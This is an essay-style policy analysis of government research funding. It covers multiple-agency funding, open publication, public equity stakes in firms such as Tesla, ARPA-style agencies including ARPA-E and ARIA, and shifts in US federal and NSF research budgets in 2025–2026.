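The National Research Council recommends having several agencies fund research because each will miss good ideas. In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to build a relational database, which stores information in linked tables. ARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned Stonebraker down because the Pentagon was already funding other database work. The NSF, an Air Force research office and another part of the Navy funded the project instead, and relational databases became a multibillion-dollar industry.

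If three agencies judge a good proposal independently, and each has an even chance of rejecting it, the chance that all three reject it is one in eight (0.5³). But a bad proposal also gets three chances of being funded, so the system wastes more money on weak projects. That waste is acceptable for small early grants, where a mistake loses little money, but probably not for a supersonic airliner.

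The agencies also have to be independent in practice. If the White House gives them all the same list of priorities, or political appointees choose the grants, a researcher may get the same answer from every agency. A smaller agency can also test an idea before a larger one funds it on a larger scale. The NSF paid for an early system at MIT that let 24 terminals share a computer. ARPA then spent $25 million on a successor, Project MAC, between 1963 and 1970, which was more than the NSF could have afforded.

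### Open results or secrecy

ARPA encouraged its researchers to publish, despite its military purpose. Berkeley gave away the source code of Stonebraker's database, and people who had worked on it took the technology into companies. Mowery thinks weak patent protection helped early computing in a similar way, because new firms could try ideas without fear of a lawsuit.

Openness benefits the country that pays for the research mainly if its own firms can use the results faster than foreign firms can. In 1950 few countries besides the United States had the companies, engineers and money to build computers from published designs. China now has all three in many fields, so openness gives the United States a smaller advantage than it once did. Secrecy also harms a country's own firms, as Britain found with Colossus. Secrecy makes most sense for a particular weapon or dangerous method, and much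 less for general research that foreign scientists could soon repeat.

### New firms or established ones

IBM invented the relational database but saw it as a threat to the database products it already sold. It also held back its researcher John Cocke's design for a faster, simpler kind of processor called RISC. ARPA then funded work on RISC processors at Berkeley and Stanford, and two young companies, Sun Microsystems and MIPS, sold the results. These cases fit Arrow's argument about secure monopolists. They also show that public research can matter even when a company has the idea first.

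Large collaborative programmes often favour older firms, which have the staff to sit on committees and write applications. One chapter in Wennberg and Sandström's book finds this pattern across the European Union. To counter it, officials can start with small awards open to anyone, then place larger orders with firms whose products pass a test. NASA did something similar with its commercial cargo programme. Simply excluding established firms would not work, because a new firm could hardly have built the Saturn V.

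### Tax or shares

In 2009 the US Energy Department supported two young companies with loans of about $500 million each. Solyndra, a solar manufacturer, went bankrupt in 2011. Tesla prospered and repaid its loan early, with interest. In *The state is America’s biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, Mazzucato (2026) objects that Tesla's loan agreement entitled the government to three million Tesla shares only if the company failed. She thinks the government should have received shares if Tesla succeeded, to cover the loss on Solyndra.

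The principle is sound, but the return depends heavily on timing. Mazzucato gives a Tesla share price of $258 to $479 for 2013, which is too high. The price was about $90 when Tesla repaid the loan that May, so three million shares would have been worth about $270 million, or roughly half the loss on Solyndra. By late August 2020 they would have been worth more than $6 billion. The government would have missed nearly all of this gain if it had sold early, and keeping the shares would have meant gambling with public money for a decade.

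Stian Westlake, then head of policy at Nesta, thinks profit-sharing is unworkable as a general rule. In Nesta's *A problem with the Entrepreneurial State*, he asks what Rolls-Royce would owe for the hundreds of pieces of publicly funded research it relies on. The charge would also fall on companies that do a lot of research, while supermarkets that profit from the resulting technology would pay nothing. British corporation tax already raised over £40 billion a year when he wrote, about eight times the science budget. Majority owners also have many ways to reduce the value of a minority shareholder's stake.

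Mazzucato replies that taxes may repay the public for general research, but that a loan or grant to one company mostly benefits that company. She adds that large firms avoid tax and spend heavily on buying back their own shares. Both are partly right. The state should receive roughly what a private investor would when it finances a single company, as it did with TSMC, but tax is a simpler and fairer way to repay the public for research that thousands of firms may use. Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest, since a government that owns part of Intel may find it harder to buy from a better competitor.

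Mazzucato has extended the argument to artificial intelligence, because DARPA paid for much of the early work on speech recognition. But Canadian grants kept Geoffrey Hinton's neural network research going, so Canadian taxpayers could make a similar claim on American companies. With so many contributors, ordinary taxation again looks more practical.

A government can also attach conditions to its money. The CHIPS Act barred companies from spending its grants on share buybacks. Companies with projects above $150 million also had to plan childcare for their workers and share profits above a certain level. Supporters of the "abundance" movement, which wants to make building easier, say such rules slow projects down. Mazzucato accepts that too many conditions can stifle business, but she would also have required seats for workers on company boards. The childcare rule works against the law's main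 aim of getting factories built because it raises costs from the start, whereas profit-sharing costs a company little unless the factory succeeds.

### Copies of ARPA

*Taking on the critics* (IMF, 2020) quotes the economist Arthur Diamond, who doubts that officials can know enough about a problem to follow useful hunches. ARPA tried to address this by hiring researchers as temporary managers and trusting them. In the 1960s and 1970s, only the head of the office and the agency's director had to approve a programme's budget. The American government has since set up similar agencies for intelligence, energy and health.

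ARPA-E, the energy agency, received its first funding in 2009. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Energy*, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that it funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-technology firms. Judging by their patents, the 25 start-ups were more inventive than every comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-technology start-ups. A likely reason is that ARPA-E can fund a prototype but cannot provide the first large order, because the Energy Department does not buy power stations the way the Pentagon buys missiles.

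Hiar (2026) reports in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* that the National Academies strongly endorsed the agency in August 2026. The Trump administration has tried to abolish the agency or shrink it drastically.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 with £800 million. Holyrood's *Risky business* (2026) describes how the agency backs new ideas in the hope of transformative discoveries. ARIA also works with outside organisations called Activation Partners, and named five more in its *Building on what works and going further* (2026).

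Some of ARIA's partners are American investors, and members of the House of Lords worry that British discoveries will leave the country. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, replied that keeping science firms in Britain is "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Her reply is reasonable, because a research agency cannot supply the customers and later investment that persuade a firm to stay. It is too early to judge ARIA's research, since even the ARPANET took more than twenty years to become a commercial network.

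### American research budgets since 2025

The Trump administration has tried to move federal research money from civilian agencies to the military. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), and the row for other agencies comes from subtraction.

| Federal research and development | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change |
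|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $91.9 billion | $112.9 billion | +23% |
| All other agencies | $100.3 billion | $68.5 billion | –32% |
| Total | $192.2 billion | $181.4 billion | –6% |

The defence increase relied on $37.1 billion of supplementary money. Without it, military research would have fallen by 18 percent.

Congress refused some of the largest cuts. The administration wanted to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by 57 percent, but in January Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than in 2024. Widder (2026) calculates in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that this amount, adjusted for inflation, is almost exactly what the agency received in 2006. The White House dismissed the agency's entire governing board that April. The administration's 2027 request would close the agency's social sciences directorate and cut the share of successful grant applications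 from 19 to 7 percent.

The NSF has also changed how it divides its money. The CHIPS Act authorised $81 billion for the agency over five years, including $20 billion for a new directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress later provided far less. For 2026, the NSF received about half of the $17.8 billion authorised.

As a result, the new directorate has grown at the expense of older ones. The NSF's main research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, reports that the technology directorate's funding rose by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent, although Congress had said that none should fall by more than 5 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent and biology 27 percent.

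Widder has spent a career arguing for the NSF. Starting the comparison in 2024 also makes the shift look more sudden than it was. The technology directorate had about $880 million in 2023, before a deep cut, so much of the 46 percent gain was a recovery. That gain equals only a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to administration, polar research and activities that cross the agency's divisions. But the longer trend is in the same direction. Since 2021, the technology directorate has grown by 144 percent and the six others have shrunk by 17 percent.

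The technology directorate plans to spend $1.5 billion on X-Labs, teams that will receive $10 million to $50 million a year as they meet agreed milestones. Such contracts suit projects with a clear goal but work badly for basic research, because nobody can write milestones for a discovery they do not expect. The directorate must also give a large part of its budget to small businesses, and Howell's results suggest that some of those awards will do well. The NSF risks funding more of what investors might fund anyway and less of what only governments are likely to pay for.

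Researchers may not receive money even after Congress has approved it. *America's compact between science and politics is broken* (Rogers, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the NSF and NIH were making about three-quarters of their usual number of grants. The NIH used to publish up to 850 calls for particular kinds of research a year, but published 120 in 2025. NASA managers moved engineers off a planned X-ray telescope before Congress had decided whether to fund it, because the president's budget left it out. The weakened team missed its deadline for cutting costs, and NASA rejected the telescope.

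### Kratsios, Donovan and a new Bush report

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended a different division of labour in a *New York Times* interview in October 2026. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) summarises his case that science is slowing down, AI is changing how people do it, and companies and philanthropists should take a larger part in discovery. He also argues that the government should demand more accountability because it spends so much on research. He complains that NIH money goes mainly to older scientists and leaves out younger ones with bold ideas.

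Donovan doubts that science is slowing but accepts the claim for the sake of argument. Private sources provide about three-quarters of the money for American research and development, so any slowdown has happened in a mostly private system. Businesses also fund a third of basic research, up from 19 percent in 2000. Most of that money goes to fields close to their products, such as AI and quantum computing. They have little reason to study the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, but that research helped lead to today's obesity drugs.

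This reply is a good argument against the claim that more private money alone will restore progress. It does not prove that private money caused a slowdown, since discoveries may be getting harder to make. Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates support Donovan because they link part of the productivity slowdown to slower growth in public research. Kratsios's complaint about older scientists may be fair, but the NIH could address it by changing who gets grants, without a budget cut.

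Other governments have chosen differently. The European Union puts more weight on shared goals and plans to invest about €1 trillion over ten years in its Green Deal for climate and energy. China sets national technology targets and backs them with state funds that buy shares in companies.

On 5 December 2026 SCSP called for a new version of Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, partly because China is now a serious rival. A new plan would have to reopen the argument over who should control the National Science Foundation (NSF). Senator Harley Kilgore wanted it to answer to elected politicians, while Bush wanted scientists to run it. President Truman vetoed the first bill to create it in 1947 because the bill gave the president too little control. The dismissal of the NSF's board in 2026 shows how much control a president now has. A new plan would also need a way for university researchers to get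 enough computing power without depending on the companies that own it.
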